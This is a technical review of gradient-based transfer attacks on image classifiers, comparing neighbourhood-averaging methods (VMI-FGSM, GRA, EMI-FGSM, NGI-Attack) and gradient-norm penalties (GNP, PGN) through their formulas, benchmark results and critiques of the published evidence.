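Wang and He used four undefended convolutional networks, each in turn as the surrogate for attacking the other three. Each attack ran for ten steps with the standard perturbation budget of 16. The table gives success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the mean over all 12 surrogate-target pairs.

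| Target | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | VNI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 43.6 | 71.7 | 51.7 | 76.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 42.4 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 35.7 | 60.2 | 41.3 | 66.0 |
| Mean of 12 pairs | 48.7 | 70.3 | 54.0 | 74.9 |

Variance tuning adds about 21 points to either baseline and barely changes success on the surrogate. Looking ahead adds roughly another five points. Sampling neighbours therefore helps, but the tuned attacks use 21 times as many gradient evaluations, and it may not be the best use of that extra computation.

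The benefit is much smaller when the attacker already transforms the image. Wang and He tested the attacks with a combination of three transformations: random resizing and padding, small shifts, and copies at reduced brightness. On the same 12 pairs, MI-FGSM with these transformations averages 83.2%, and variance tuning raises it only to 86.3%. The gain is smaller because there is less room for improvement at that level and because the transformations have some of the same effect as sampling neighbours.

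Wang and He varied the two settings with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. At $\beta = 0$ the attack is MI-FGSM. Even a radius of a fifth of the budget improved transfer markedly. Success against undefended models peaked at a radius of $1.5\epsilon$, where success against adversarially trained models was still rising. That radius is 24 on the 0 to 255 scale, and uniform noise over ±24 has a standard deviation of 13.9. Wu and colleagues chose a similar value, 15, for their Gaussian noise, although the two teams used different attacks and surrogates.

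Wang and He fixed the radius at $1.5\epsilon$ and used 20 neighbours, because attack success rose strongly as the number increased from zero to 20 and only slowly after that.

### Weighting by similarity

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) argues that a correction from the previous step can't accurately describe the loss surface at the current one, and that an attack should account for how well the current gradient agrees with the gradients of its neighbours. Its Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) samples neighbours at every step and uses them in that same step.

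Let $G$ be the gradient at the current image and $\bar G$ the neighbours' average. GRA computes the cosine similarity between the two and uses it to set their weights:

$$s = \frac{G \cdot \bar G}{\|G\|_2 \, \|\bar G\|_2}, \qquad W = s\, G + (1 - s)\, \bar G .$$

$W$ then replaces the gradient in MI-FGSM. The attack uses only the current gradient when $G$ and $\bar G$ point the same way ($s = 1$), and only the average when they are perpendicular ($s = 0$). Zhu and colleagues reason that a gradient that agrees with the neighbourhood average needs little correction, and that when the two disagree, the average is more trustworthy because it comes from many points.

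The formula matters most when the similarity is low, because two nearly parallel gradients give almost the same direction whatever their weights. Suppose again that the current gradient consists of a shared part of length 1 and perpendicular noise of length 3, and that averaging removes the noise completely. Then $s$ is 0.32. The combined gradient keeps the whole shared part and reduces the noise to length 0.95, so its cosine with the shared part is 0.73, compared with 0.32 for the current gradient.

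In this example the plain average would do even better, with a cosine of 1. Keeping some of the current gradient can help only if the average is inaccurate, for instance because the neighbours are so far away that it misses the local trend. GRA samples from much further away than VMI-FGSM. Its success rate peaked at a radius of $3.5\epsilon$, or 56 on the 0 to 255 scale, and Zhu and colleagues say the weighting makes that radius usable. This is plausible, but they did not test a plain average at the same radius.

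A variant called I-GRA computes a separate similarity for each neighbour, combines each neighbour's gradient with the current one, and averages the results. It did slightly worse than GRA, averaging 83.7% over the 12 undefended pairs compared with 84.4%.

### Shrinking the steps of pixels that fluctuate

GRA also changes how far each pixel moves. Zhu and colleagues noticed that after ten steps of 1.6, five existing attacks had changed pixel values by an average of only 10 to 11, although the budget allowed 16. A pixel that took eight steps one way and two back would change by 9.6, close to that average.

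They considered two explanations: pixels might stop changing early, or they might keep reversing direction. They tracked pixel values on 1,000 images under MI-FGSM and Admix, an attack that mixes small amounts of other images into the input. More than 95% of pixel values were still changing at the last steps, which ruled out early stopping. Pixels often reversed direction, and near the end more than half did so from one step to the next.

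GRA responds with what Zhu and colleagues call a decay indicator, a separate multiplier $M$ for each pixel's step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left[\, x_t + \alpha\, M_{t+1} \odot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \,\right] ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The multiplier is 1 on the first step. Whenever the sign of a pixel's running sum changes, GRA multiplies that pixel's $M$ by $\eta = 0.94$, and otherwise leaves it alone. The decay is gentle: a pixel that reverses at all nine opportunities still takes a last step of 57% of the original length. It is also permanent, so a pixel that reverses early and then settles keeps its shorter step.

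The reasoning is that a pixel that keeps reversing is probably overshooting a nearby best value, so shorter steps would bring it closer. However, a pixel can also reverse because its gradient is noisy. In the sine example, the best value is always at the upper limit, however often the raw gradient changes sign, and shorter steps would not bring the pixel closer to it.

### How much each part of GRA contributes

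GRA averages 84.4%, which is 14 points higher than VMI-FGSM and nearly 10 points higher than VNI-FGSM, with the same number of gradient evaluations. Zhu and colleagues' figures for those two attacks match Wang and He's to the decimal place, so they probably come from the earlier paper, not new runs. Even so, a different choice of images could not explain a 14-point gap. On undefended models, GRA leads Admix, which averages 82.7%, by less than two points.

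GRA also needs fewer samples than VNI-FGSM. When attacks were transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, GRA reached a 78.1% success rate with five neighbours per step, slightly above VNI-FGSM's 76.5% with 20. GRA's success rate against undefended models rose rapidly up to about 20 neighbours and then levelled off.

Zhu and colleagues did not test the weighting and the decay separately, so their ablation gives only a partial answer. Their experiment on $\eta$ comes closest, because the decay is off at $\eta = 1$. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, they tried values from 0.5 to 1 and found success highest near 0.94. Average success on undefended targets stayed between roughly 79% and 84%, so the decay can't add more than about five points. GRA leads VMI-FGSM by 17 points on those targets, so most of that lead must come from the way it uses neighbours.

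The wider radius alone is an unlikely explanation, since VMI-FGSM's success against undefended models peaked at a radius of $1.5\epsilon$. The remaining explanations are the weighting, the use of neighbours from the current step, or either combined with the wider radius. A comparison with plain averaging and the same decay would help separate these explanations.

### Sampling along the previous gradient

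The enhanced-momentum attack, EMI-FGSM, takes its samples along a line. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* from NI-FGSM, which looks ahead along the running sum of all past gradients. They suspected that old gradients make this sum a poor guide to the current surroundings, and tried looking ahead along the most recent gradient alone. (Xiaosen Wang is the first author of this paper, the variance-tuning paper and the 2026 benchmark.)

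With that small change, adversarial examples crafted on Inception-v3 fooled three undefended networks 56.1% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for NI-FGSM and 40.9% for MI-FGSM. All three methods use one gradient evaluation per step, so the improvement requires no extra gradient evaluations.

EMI-FGSM extends the idea from one point to several. It places $N$ points along the previous step's average gradient and averages the gradients there with equal weights:

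$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla J(x_t + c_i\, \bar g_{t-1}, y) .$$

The result replaces the current gradient in the momentum update. The standard version uses 11 coefficients $c_i$, evenly spaced from −7 to 7, which place five points ahead of the current image, five behind it and one on it. The coefficients multiply the gradient itself, so the distance in pixel values depends on the gradient's size, and the 7 is not comparable with the radius in VMI-FGSM or GRA.

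This version averaged 67.4% on the same three targets. On Inception-v4 it reached 72.7% with 11 gradient evaluations per step, about the same as the 71.7% that Wang and He report for VMI-FGSM, which uses 21.

The exact spacing of the points doesn't seem to matter. In a separate experiment, success against Inception-v4 was 74.4% with even spacing, 74.7% with uniform random coefficients and 73.0% with Gaussian ones. The evenly spaced attack scored 72.7% with the same settings in the main experiment. That 1.7-point difference between two measurements of the same attack is as large as the biggest difference between the three kinds of spacing. Success rose as the largest coefficient increased to 3, stayed about level from 4 to 7, and then fell slightly. Using more than 11 samples brought only small improvements.

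Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that sampling along the running sum gave considerably lower success than sampling along the previous gradient, which fits their suspicion about old gradients. Sampling random neighbours also did considerably worse against undefended models, but this comparison was unfair to random sampling. Their random neighbours lay within one step length ($0.1\epsilon$) of the current image, while the best radius in Wang and He's experiments was 15 times as large. Sampling along the previous gradient is therefore better than sampling a very small random neighbourhood, but it remains unclear whether it is better than sampling a well-chosen one.

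*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It keeps the random distances but uses the gradient at the previous sample to set each sample's direction.

### The three attacks in one benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows a comparison on newer targets, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. These are the mean success rates over its undefended targets:

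| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| VMI-FGSM | 65.0 | 46.7 |
| EMI-FGSM | 76.9 | 44.4 |
| GRA | 83.3 | 63.0 |

GRA is well ahead on both kinds of target, which is good independent support for the results of Zhu and colleagues. It is also the only one of the four with a noticeably lower success rate on the surrogate, at 97.5% compared with at least 99.6% for the others. One would expect a small loss like this from an attack that fits the surrogate's details less closely.

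EMI-FGSM beats VMI-FGSM by 12 points on convolutional networks but trails it slightly on transformers. Whether it is better to sample along a line, as EMI-FGSM does, or from random neighbours, as VMI-FGSM does, therefore depends on the target, and a ranking from convolutional networks alone would have been misleading. Sampling along a line may smooth out less of what is specific to convolutional networks, the surrogate's family, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

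### Gradients from near the clean image

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, use "neighbourhood" differently, to mean the region around the original image. The neighbourhood gradients come from the early steps of the attack, before the image has moved far, rather than from randomly sampled neighbours. They believe that these gradients transfer better than later ones, which increasingly fit the surrogate.

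To support this, they ran extra steps near the original image before the real attack and carried over the accumulated momentum. One extra step raised the success rate considerably, and the improvement levelled off after about five. But the extra steps also added gradient evaluations and gave the attack a steadier direction from the start. Either could explain some of the improvement, even if early gradients were no better than late ones.

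The Neighbourhood Gradient Information attack, or NGI-Attack, does its preparation within the usual ten steps. After $K = 5$ steps, it resets the image to the original but keeps the running sum of gradients. Guo and colleagues call this Example Backtracking. At the usual step size of 1.6, the remaining five steps could change a pixel by only 8, half the budget.

Their remedy, Multiplex Mask, adds a parallel branch that sees a copy of the current image with about 10% of its pixels, chosen at random, set to zero. Each branch computes its own gradient and keeps its own running sum, and the image moves by the total of their steps:

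$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left[\, x_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g^{\mathrm{mask}}_{t+1}) \,\right] .$$

The two branches effectively have equal weight in each pixel's update. If they agree, the pixel moves by 3.2, so five steps can reach the full budget of 16. The pixel does not change if they disagree.

Guo and colleagues say the method takes no additional time because there are still ten steps, but each step computes two gradients, so the attack uses 20 gradient evaluations where MI-FGSM uses 10. Variance tuning uses far more. On 12 pairs of undefended convolutional networks, the method raised MI-FGSM's average from 48.4% to 64.7%. On two transformers, the average rose from 11.5% to 17.5%, which is still very low. Adding the method to NI-FGSM gave only 62.0% on the convolutional pairs, so looking ahead didn't help here, although it did with variance tuning.

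The ablation of the two parts used a stronger baseline with random resizing, shifts and scaled copies. From Inception-v3 to three undefended networks, the averages were:

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 79.7 |
| Backtracking with doubled steps | 83.4 |
| Masked branch only | 78.7 |
| Backtracking with two unmasked branches | 87.3 |
| Backtracking with one normal and one masked branch | 88.0 |

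Backtracking helps on its own, and adding a second branch helps about as much again. The mask adds less than a point on these targets, although it helped more against adversarially trained models. The unmasked branches presumably help because the baseline resizes the image at random, so the two branches receive different copies. If so, much of this part's benefit comes from combining gradients from varied inputs, as in the other attacks.

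At the settings their designers chose, the four attacks collect and combine gradients as follows:

| Attack | Where the gradients come from | How the attack combines them | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMI-FGSM | The current image and 20 random neighbours within 1.5ε | Adds the previous step's difference between neighbour mean and centre to the current gradient | 21 |
| GRA | The current image and 20 random neighbours within 3.5ε | Weights the current gradient by its similarity to the neighbour mean, and the mean by the remainder | 21 |
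| EMI-FGSM | 11 evenly spaced points along the previous average gradient | Equal weights | 11 |
| NGI-Attack | The current image and a masked copy, with a return to the original image after five steps | Separate running sums with an equal say in each step | 2 |

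## Penalising the gradient norm

Neighbourhood averaging favours broad peaks because it blurs out narrow ones. A gradient-norm penalty is a more direct way to look for flat ground. Within the usual perturbation budget, the attacker maximises

$$L(x') = J(x', y) - \lambda\,\|\nabla J(x', y)\|_2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the Euclidean length. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much loss the attacker will give up for a smaller gradient, and at $\lambda = 0$ the attack is an ordinary one.

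Moving the image a short distance $\lambda$ in the direction of steepest descent lowers the loss by about $\lambda\|\nabla J\|$, so $L$ is roughly the lowest loss within $\lambda$ of the image. An attacker who maximises $L$ therefore seeks an example whose loss would stay high even if the loss surface shifted by $\lambda$ in the worst direction. Smoothing seeks an example whose loss stays high on average over many random shifts.

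### How the penalty changes the gradient

To climb $L$, the attacker needs its gradient. Let $u = \nabla J / \|\nabla J\|_2$ be the unit vector pointing straight uphill. The chain rule has two parts here. The length of a vector $v$ changes with $v$ at the rate $v/\|v\|_2$, which for the gradient is $u$, and the gradient changes with the image at the rate $H$, the Hessian. Multiplying the two gives $\nabla\|\nabla J\|_2 = Hu$, and therefore

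$$\nabla L = \nabla J - \lambda H u .$$

$Hu$ is a Hessian-vector product, the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves in the uphill direction $u$. The penalty lowers the pixel derivatives that increase along $u$ and raises those that decrease.

Take an image with two pixels, a gradient of $(3, 4)$, a Hessian of $\mathrm{diag}(50, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.12$. The gradient has length 5, so $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $Hu = (30, 0)$. The penalised gradient is

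$$(3, 4) - 0.12 \cdot (30, 0) = (-0.6, 4) .$$

The first pixel's derivative has changed sign, so the attack now lowers that pixel instead of raising it. Lowering it by 0.06 would bring its slope to zero and reduce the gradient norm from 5 to 4. The loss would fall by 0.09 and the penalty by 0.12, so $L$ would rise by 0.03.

A sign-gradient attack amplifies this small preference because it moves both pixels by the full step $\alpha$, even though −0.6 is small beside 4. An unpenalised step raises the loss by about $7\alpha$, while the penalised step raises it by only about $\alpha$, because moving the first pixel cancels most of the gain from moving the second.

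If the first pixel's curvature were −50, as on the upper slopes of a peak, the penalised gradient would be $(6.6, 4)$ and the step would stay the same. In I-FGSM, the penalty affects a step only at pixels where it changes the derivative's sign. In MI-FGSM, it can also affect steps by changing the running sum.

### Replacing the Hessian with a second gradient

For a 299 by 299 colour image, the Hessian has about 72 billion entries. The attacker needs only the product $Hu$, and can estimate it by computing the gradient at a second point and measuring the change.

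The GNP attack takes its second gradient a distance $r$ uphill. This forward difference gives $Hu \approx [\nabla J(x + ru) - \nabla J(x)]/r$, so the penalised gradient becomes

$$\nabla L(x) \approx (1+\beta)\,\nabla J(x) - \beta\,\nabla J(x + ru), \qquad \beta = \lambda / r .$$

Ge and colleagues use a backward difference in their PGN attack, which applies the penalty at random neighbours instead of at the current image. The second point lies a distance $\alpha$ downhill, and the result is

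$$\nabla L(x) \approx (1-\delta)\,\nabla J(x) + \delta\,\nabla J(x - \alpha u), \qquad \delta = \lambda / \alpha .$$

This distance is set to the attack's step size, so the two share a symbol. Both forms require two gradient evaluations instead of the ordinary attack's one.

If the loss is quadratic, the two forms agree exactly. The gradient of a quadratic changes at a constant rate, so $\nabla J(x + ru) = \nabla J(x) + rHu$ and $\nabla J(x - \alpha u) = \nabla J(x) - \alpha Hu$. Substituting these gives

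$$(1+\beta)\nabla J - \beta(\nabla J + rHu) = \nabla J - \lambda Hu ,$$
$$(1-\delta)\nabla J + \delta(\nabla J - \alpha Hu) = \nabla J - \lambda Hu .$$

The two-pixel example confirms this. With GNP's usual $\beta = 0.8$, a penalty of 0.12 requires $r = 0.15$. The gradient at the uphill point is $(7.5, 4)$, so GNP computes $1.8 \cdot (3, 4) - 0.8 \cdot (7.5, 4) = (-0.6, 4)$. With PGN's usual $\delta = 0.5$, the same penalty requires a distance of $\alpha = 0.24$. The gradient at the downhill point is $(-4.2, 4)$, and averaging it with $(3, 4)$ again gives $(-0.6, 4)$.

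Because real losses are not quadratic, the direction of the second point matters. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* that a finite difference averages the curvature along the line between the two points. GNP therefore uses the curvature just uphill of the image, while the backward form uses the curvature just downhill.

The two forms also reverse the sign of a pixel's derivative under different conditions. At $\beta = 0.8$, GNP reverses it only if the derivative at the uphill point is more than 2.25 times the derivative at the current point. In the example it grows from 3 to 7.5, a factor of 2.5. At $\delta = 0.5$, the backward form reverses it only if the derivative at the downhill point has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude, as −4.2 does.

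GNP can therefore move a pixel against both of the gradients it computes. When $\delta$ is at most 1, the backward form is a weighted average of the two gradients, so it can't do this.

### From training to attacks

The penalty comes from work on training neural networks. In *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022) added a term to the training loss that penalises the norm of its gradient with respect to the weights, so that training would end at flatter minima. They justified this with the mean value theorem, which bounds the change in loss between two points by the distance between them times the gradient norm at some point in between. As the second point approaches the first, the gradient norm in that bound approaches its value at the first point.

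For weights $w$, with $u$ now the uphill direction in the space of weights, their gradient is

$$(1-\delta)\,\nabla J(w) + \delta\,\nabla J(w + ru), \qquad \delta = \lambda / r .$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ gives sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an earlier training method that uses only the gradient at the uphill point. Zhao and colleagues found that values of $\delta$ around 0.7 or 0.8 worked better. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the test error was 3.53% with standard training, 2.78% with SAM and 2.52% with their penalty.

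Training minimises the loss and an attack maximises it, so a step uphill in training corresponds to a step downhill in an attack. The backward form is therefore the attack that mirrors this training method, because it takes its second gradient at a point where the loss is lower, which is worse for the attacker. GNP's forward form mirrors a training method that takes its second gradient downhill.

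Karakida and colleagues compared both directions in training. Networks generalised better when the second point was uphill, especially with a fairly large step. By analogy, the backward form should suit attacks better, but the published results for GNP and PGN can't show whether it does, because PGN also averages over neighbours.

Researchers first used penalties on the input gradient to train networks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) traces them to work by Drucker and LeCun in 1991, and uses one to defend against adversarial examples. This defence trains the network so that the loss is flat around the training images, whereas an attack that penalises the gradient norm searches for an image where the loss is already flat.

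Zhao and colleagues distinguish their weight-space penalty from methods that make a network less sensitive to its input, so their results don't show that an adversarial example with a small input gradient will transfer. That inference relies on the analogy between making an adversarial example and training a model.

### How much GNP improves transfer

Wu and colleagues tested GNP by attacking ten convolutional networks with adversarial examples crafted on ResNet-50. They used 5,000 images that all 11 models classified correctly, and ran every attack for 100 steps with $r = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.8$. At a budget of 8/255, they report that GNP raised the average black-box success rate from 27.46% to 53.97% for I-FGSM and from 38.53% to 52.20% for MI-FGSM. The largest gain on a single target was 33 percentage points, for I-FGSM against a wide residual network.

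They also added GNP to two attacks that use input transformations. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient evaluation. TIM blurs the gradient, which approximates averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the image. The table gives the black-box averages without and with GNP, recalculated from the rates for individual targets because some of the printed averages are off by as much as two points.

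| Attack | 16/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 48.4 → 65.1 | 27.5 → 54.0 | 11.7 → 22.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 62.7 → 79.0 | 38.5 → 52.1 | 16.9 → 30.0 |
| DIM | 87.4 → 91.6 | 61.2 → 71.9 | 27.7 → 40.5 |
| TIM | 71.3 → 84.3 | 42.7 → 58.0 | 17.8 → 32.2 |

GNP helped in all 12 comparisons, usually by 10 to 17 points. The smallest gain was for DIM at 16/255, where there was little room for improvement. With GNP, momentum adds 14 points at 16/255 and 8 points at 4/255, but at 8/255 the attack does slightly better without momentum, which is hard to explain. The 26-point gain for I-FGSM at 8/255 therefore looks like an outlier.

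GNP also used twice as many gradient evaluations as the attacks it improved, 200 per image compared with 100. Extra steps alone would probably not have closed the gap, since they help I-FGSM little and sometimes make it worse, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is an independent check with the same surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. These are the mean success rates on its undefended targets:

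| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four vision transformers | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 29.3 | 12.3 | 1 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 1 |
| IE-FGSM | 58.0 | 30.1 | 2 |
| GNP | 59.5 | 30.1 | 2 |

GNP leads MI-FGSM by about 10 points on convolutional networks and 7 on transformers. Its lead over I-FGSM is much larger, but would overstate the penalty's effect if this version of GNP also uses momentum. The gain over MI-FGSM is smaller than the 16 points that Wu and colleagues found at the same budget, and Ge and colleagues measured an even smaller gain.

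IE-FGSM and GNP succeed almost equally often, which raises doubts about why GNP works. IE-FGSM averages the gradient at the current image with the gradient at a point further along the same direction, so it adds the uphill gradient that GNP subtracts. For a very short step, this average is about $\nabla J + \tfrac{s}{2}Hu$, where $s$ is the distance to the second point. This is the gradient of a loss that rewards a large gradient norm instead of penalising it.

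GNP and IE-FGSM may succeed for different reasons. Over a longer step, IE-FGSM smooths out local fluctuations, much as neighbourhood averaging does, and the two attacks may place their second points at different distances. Still, GNP's success rate alone is weak evidence that it works by reducing the gradient norm.

### Step length and penalty strength

Wu and colleagues varied GNP's two settings, $\beta$ and $r$, for I-FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Values of $\beta$ from 0.6 to 1.6 gave similar improvements over $\beta = 0$. The step length $r$ also made little difference, though 0.01 gave the most stable results. Wu and colleagues describe $r$ as the radius of the region that should be flat, so a larger value is better until the finite difference becomes too inaccurate.

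The weak effect of $r$ is surprising. Since $\lambda = \beta r$, halving $r$ with $\beta$ fixed also halves the penalty. If the difference between the two gradients shrank in proportion to $r$, as it does for a smooth loss, the penalty's effect on each step would halve too. The effect may be weak because the gradient fluctuates over distances shorter than $r$. The difference would then stay about the same size as $r$ changed, but it would no longer be a good estimate of the curvature at the image.

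The distances involved are also very small. Spreading a movement of Euclidean length 0.01 evenly over a 299 by 299 image changes each pixel by about 0.005 on the 0 to 255 scale. A single step of the attack at 8/255 changes each pixel by 0.08, about 16 times as much. With $\lambda = 0.008$, the penalty directly protects the example only against shifts of about that Euclidean length, although the loss surfaces of two different networks could easily differ by far more. For flatness to explain GNP's gains, places that are flat over such short distances must also tend to be flat over longer ones.

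PGN's step has a similar ambiguity. The derivation by Ge and colleagues divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, but their printed algorithm divides it by the sum of its absolute values. For an image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, that sum can be hundreds of times larger than the Euclidean length, which would shorten the step by the same factor. Reproducing the attack therefore requires checking which version the code uses.

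### Exact and approximate second derivatives

Software can also calculate $Hu$ exactly without building the Hessian, by differentiating through the gradient computation itself. This technique, known as double backpropagation, takes more time and memory than a second ordinary gradient. Ge and colleagues compared it with the finite difference, adding the penalty to I-FGSM with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

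| Version of I-FGSM | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | Seconds per 1,000 images | Memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 27.8 | 19.1 | 38.1 | 35.2 | 52 | 1,631 |
| Exact penalty | 39.2 | 30.2 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 470 | 7,887 |
| Finite difference | 37.9 | 28.6 | 45.7 | 44.6 | 96 | 1,631 |

The exact penalty raised the average over the four targets by 10.4 points, and the finite difference raised it by 9.2. The approximation kept almost nine tenths of the benefit in about a fifth of the time. The exact penalty's gain also gives some support to GNP's stated mechanism, since the exact version follows the true gradient of $L$ and doesn't use a second point whose gradient could help in some other way.

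The finite difference is faster than the exact calculation by a substantial constant factor. Ge and colleagues say that the exact calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of pixels, which would be true if the attack had to build the whole Hessian. Storing the Hessian's 72 billion entries at four bytes each would take nearly 290 GB, but their exact version used about 8 GB.

Studies of training found much the same. In a preliminary test in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), a network reached 94.34% accuracy with the exact calculation and 94.20% with forward differences. One full experiment took 8 hours 40 minutes with the exact calculation and 3 hours 14 minutes with forward differences. Even a second ordinary gradient doubles the computation needed for training, and *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and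 Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) reduces this by penalising only a few chosen layers. An attack has no comparable shortcut because it differentiates with respect to the pixels, not the weights of separate layers.

The finite difference doesn't have to be very precise, because the attack uses only signs. Ge and colleagues found that perturbations made with the exact product and with the finite difference had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. When they shortened the step in the full PGN attack, success on Inception-v4 fell from 91.6% at $\alpha = 0.0063$ to 86.4% at 0.0001 and 85.3% at 0.00001.

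This does not show that a more accurate derivative transfers worse. Since $\lambda = \delta\alpha$, shortening the step with $\delta$ fixed also weakens the penalty, by a factor of more than 600 at the shortest step. Ge and colleagues explain the fall by noting that the two gradients become nearly identical, so the penalty disappears. A test of accuracy alone would hold $\lambda$ constant by increasing $\delta$ as the step became shorter.

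### Small gradients in the wrong places

A small gradient norm does not by itself mean that an attack has succeeded, because the norm is also small where the surrogate is confidently correct, which is where most attacks start. For a two-class linear classifier with weights $w$ that gives the correct label a probability $p$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$ and the input gradient has length $(1-p)\|w\|$. This length is only $0.001\|w\|$ at $p = 0.999$, but almost $\|w\|$ at $p = 0.001$, when the attack has clearly succeeded. Minimising the gradient norm alone would therefore make the classifier more certain of the correct label.

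The loss term $J$ has to outweigh this pull. For the same classifier, the penalised gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

$$1 - \lambda\|w\|\,p .$$

If $\lambda\|w\|$ is below 1, this factor is always positive and the attack always increases the loss. If $\lambda\|w\|$ is 2, the factor is negative when $p$ is above one half, so the attack moves every correctly classified image in the wrong direction.

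The finite differences change this threshold. When $p$ is close to 1, GNP with $\beta = 0.8$ already reverses direction once $\lambda\|w\|$ exceeds about 0.65, because the gradient grows faster than linearly in the uphill direction. The backward form with $\delta = 0.5$ never reverses, because its two gradients point the same way. A deep network is not linear, but the example gives a reason to expect the backward form to be safer when the penalty is strong.

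Zhao and colleagues saw the corresponding failure in training when they raised $\delta$ above 1. At $\delta = 2$ the gradient norm fell almost to zero right after training began. At lower values it held steady for a while before collapsing, and the test error rose as soon as the norm collapsed. The networks ended with different error rates although their gradient norms were all near zero, so the norm alone did not distinguish better solutions from worse ones.

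Niu and colleagues likewise argue that an adversarial attack has to keep the loss high as well as find a flat region. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, report a related problem in their own attack, which adds two gradient differences to the current gradient. The average value of the combined gradient became negative after about the seventh step. They took this as a sign that the attack had stopped increasing the loss, and added the gradients from the three extra points to correct it. This raised the success rate on all six unseen models they tested.

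Their explanation is uncertain. A gradient with a negative average can still point towards higher loss, because some pixels have to become darker to increase it. A direct test would check whether the combined direction still raises $J$, which for a small unsigned step requires $\lambda\,u^\top H u$ to be less than $\|\nabla J\|_2$. The correction also averaged in more gradients from nearby points, which could have improved transfer even if the original direction was sound.

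Another limit is that the penalty is zero at the top of both narrow and broad peaks, because the gradient is zero there. In the earlier example, $L$ is therefore 12 at the top of the narrow peak, $12 - 50d^2$, and 10 at the top of the broad one, $10 - 0.5d^2$. An attacker who could reach either top exactly would still choose the narrow peak. The penalty changes the choice only if the search stops short. At a distance of 0.1 from each top, with $\lambda = 0.2$, $L$ is 9.5 for the narrow peak and about 9.98 for the broad one.

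Attacks with steps of fixed length often stop short, so a penalty at the current image can still steer them away from sharp peaks, but only because the search is imprecise. Zhang and colleagues call small flat areas surrounded by steep ones "deceptive flatness", and suggest that saturated parts of the loss function may cause some of them. To detect these areas, an attacker has to measure the gradient at some distance from the current image, as PGN does.

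## Combining the penalty with neighbourhood averaging

PGN, the 2023 attack by Ge and colleagues, applies the gradient-norm penalty at random points around the image and averages the results, so it can detect narrow peaks that a penalty at the image itself would miss. It transfers much better than MI-FGSM, variance tuning or GNP. Its success could come from either the penalty or the averaging.

### The ideal objective

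PGN starts from an objective that it never optimises directly:

$$\max_{x'} \left[\, J(x', y) - \lambda \max_{z \in \mathcal{B}_\zeta(x')} \|\nabla J(z, y)\|_2 \,\right] ,$$

within the usual perturbation budget. $\mathcal{B}_\zeta(x')$ is the set of points within the neighbourhood radius $\zeta$ of the adversarial example $x'$. The penalty is therefore on the largest gradient norm anywhere in the neighbourhood, which is also how Ge and colleagues define flatness.

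The largest norm is useful because it limits how far the loss can fall nearby. A move of length $s$ inside the neighbourhood changes the loss by at most $s$ times that norm. An example with a high loss and a small maximum norm therefore keeps a fairly high loss if the target's loss surface is shifted a short distance in any direction.

In the two-peak example, this objective correctly scores the broad peak higher than the narrow one, even at their exact tops. If $\zeta = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the narrow peak ($12 - 50d^2$) has a slope of 40 at the edge of the neighbourhood, so the objective at its top is $12 - 0.2 \cdot 40 = 4$. The broad peak ($10 - 0.5d^2$) has a slope of 0.4 there, so the objective at its top is 9.92.

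Finding the largest gradient norm for a real image requires a hard search over hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and the attacker would have to repeat it at every step.

### The algorithm

PGN replaces that search with random sampling. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Pick a random neighbour of the current image by adding noise drawn uniformly from $[-\zeta, \zeta]$ to every pixel value.
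2. Compute the gradient $g'$ at the neighbour.
3. Move a short distance downhill from the neighbour and compute a second gradient, $g^*$.
4. Combine them as $(1-\delta)\,g' + \delta\,g^*$, the backward form of the gradient-norm penalty.
5. Repeat for $N = 20$ neighbours and average the results.
6. Use this average in place of the current gradient in MI-FGSM.

The attack takes 40 gradient evaluations per step, or 400 over ten steps, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM and 210 for VMI-FGSM. It never uses the gradient at the current image.

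If $N$ were very large, each average would be the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\, J(x' + r, y) - \lambda \|\nabla J(x' + r, y)\|_2 \,\right] ,$$

apart from the error in the finite difference. This differs from the ideal objective in two important ways.

**An average replaces the maximum.** Ge and colleagues say they penalise the maximum because averaged gradients can miss sharp regions, but random sampling can miss them too. Suppose the gradient norm is 100 in 1% of the neighbourhood and 1 everywhere else. The average norm is only about 2, and a random sample of 20 neighbours misses the steep part entirely 82% of the time. An attack based on the average therefore can't guarantee that the loss stays high throughout the neighbourhood.

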